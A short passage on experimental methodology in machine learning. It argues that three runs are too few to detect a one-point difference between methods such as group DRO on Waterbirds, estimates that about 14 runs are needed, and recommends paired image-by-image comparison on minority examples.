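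Three runs per method are usually too few to detect a difference of about one point. Kim and colleagues report a spread of 1.3 points for group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds. If both methods vary that much from run to run, each needs about 14 runs before a one-point difference equals two standard errors. More runs don't make up for a small test set, so researchers should also compare the methods image by image and report how many minority images each one gets right that the other gets wrong.
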